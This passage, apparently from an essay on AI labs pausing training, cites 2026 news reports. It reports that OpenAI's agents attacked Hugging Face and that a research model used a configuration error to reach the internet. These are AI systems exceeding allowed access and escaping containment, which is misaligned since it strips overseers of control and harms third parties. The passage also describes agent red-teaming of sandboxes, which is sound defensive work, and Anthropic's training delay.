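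At least one developer put off some of these bets in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, when it restarted the run under new safety and security requirements. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause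 over security concerns*, and OpenAI later said it had hurt the company competitively. Both pauses followed an incident and delayed training without cancelling it.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. In November, Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay that no incident had prompted. It postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to allow more time for security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable.

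The wait applies when one upgrade begins to contribute to the next. Like the linear agent's decision to skip an upgrade, the wait is worthwhile in the betting model only if the company uses the time to make later upgrades safer.
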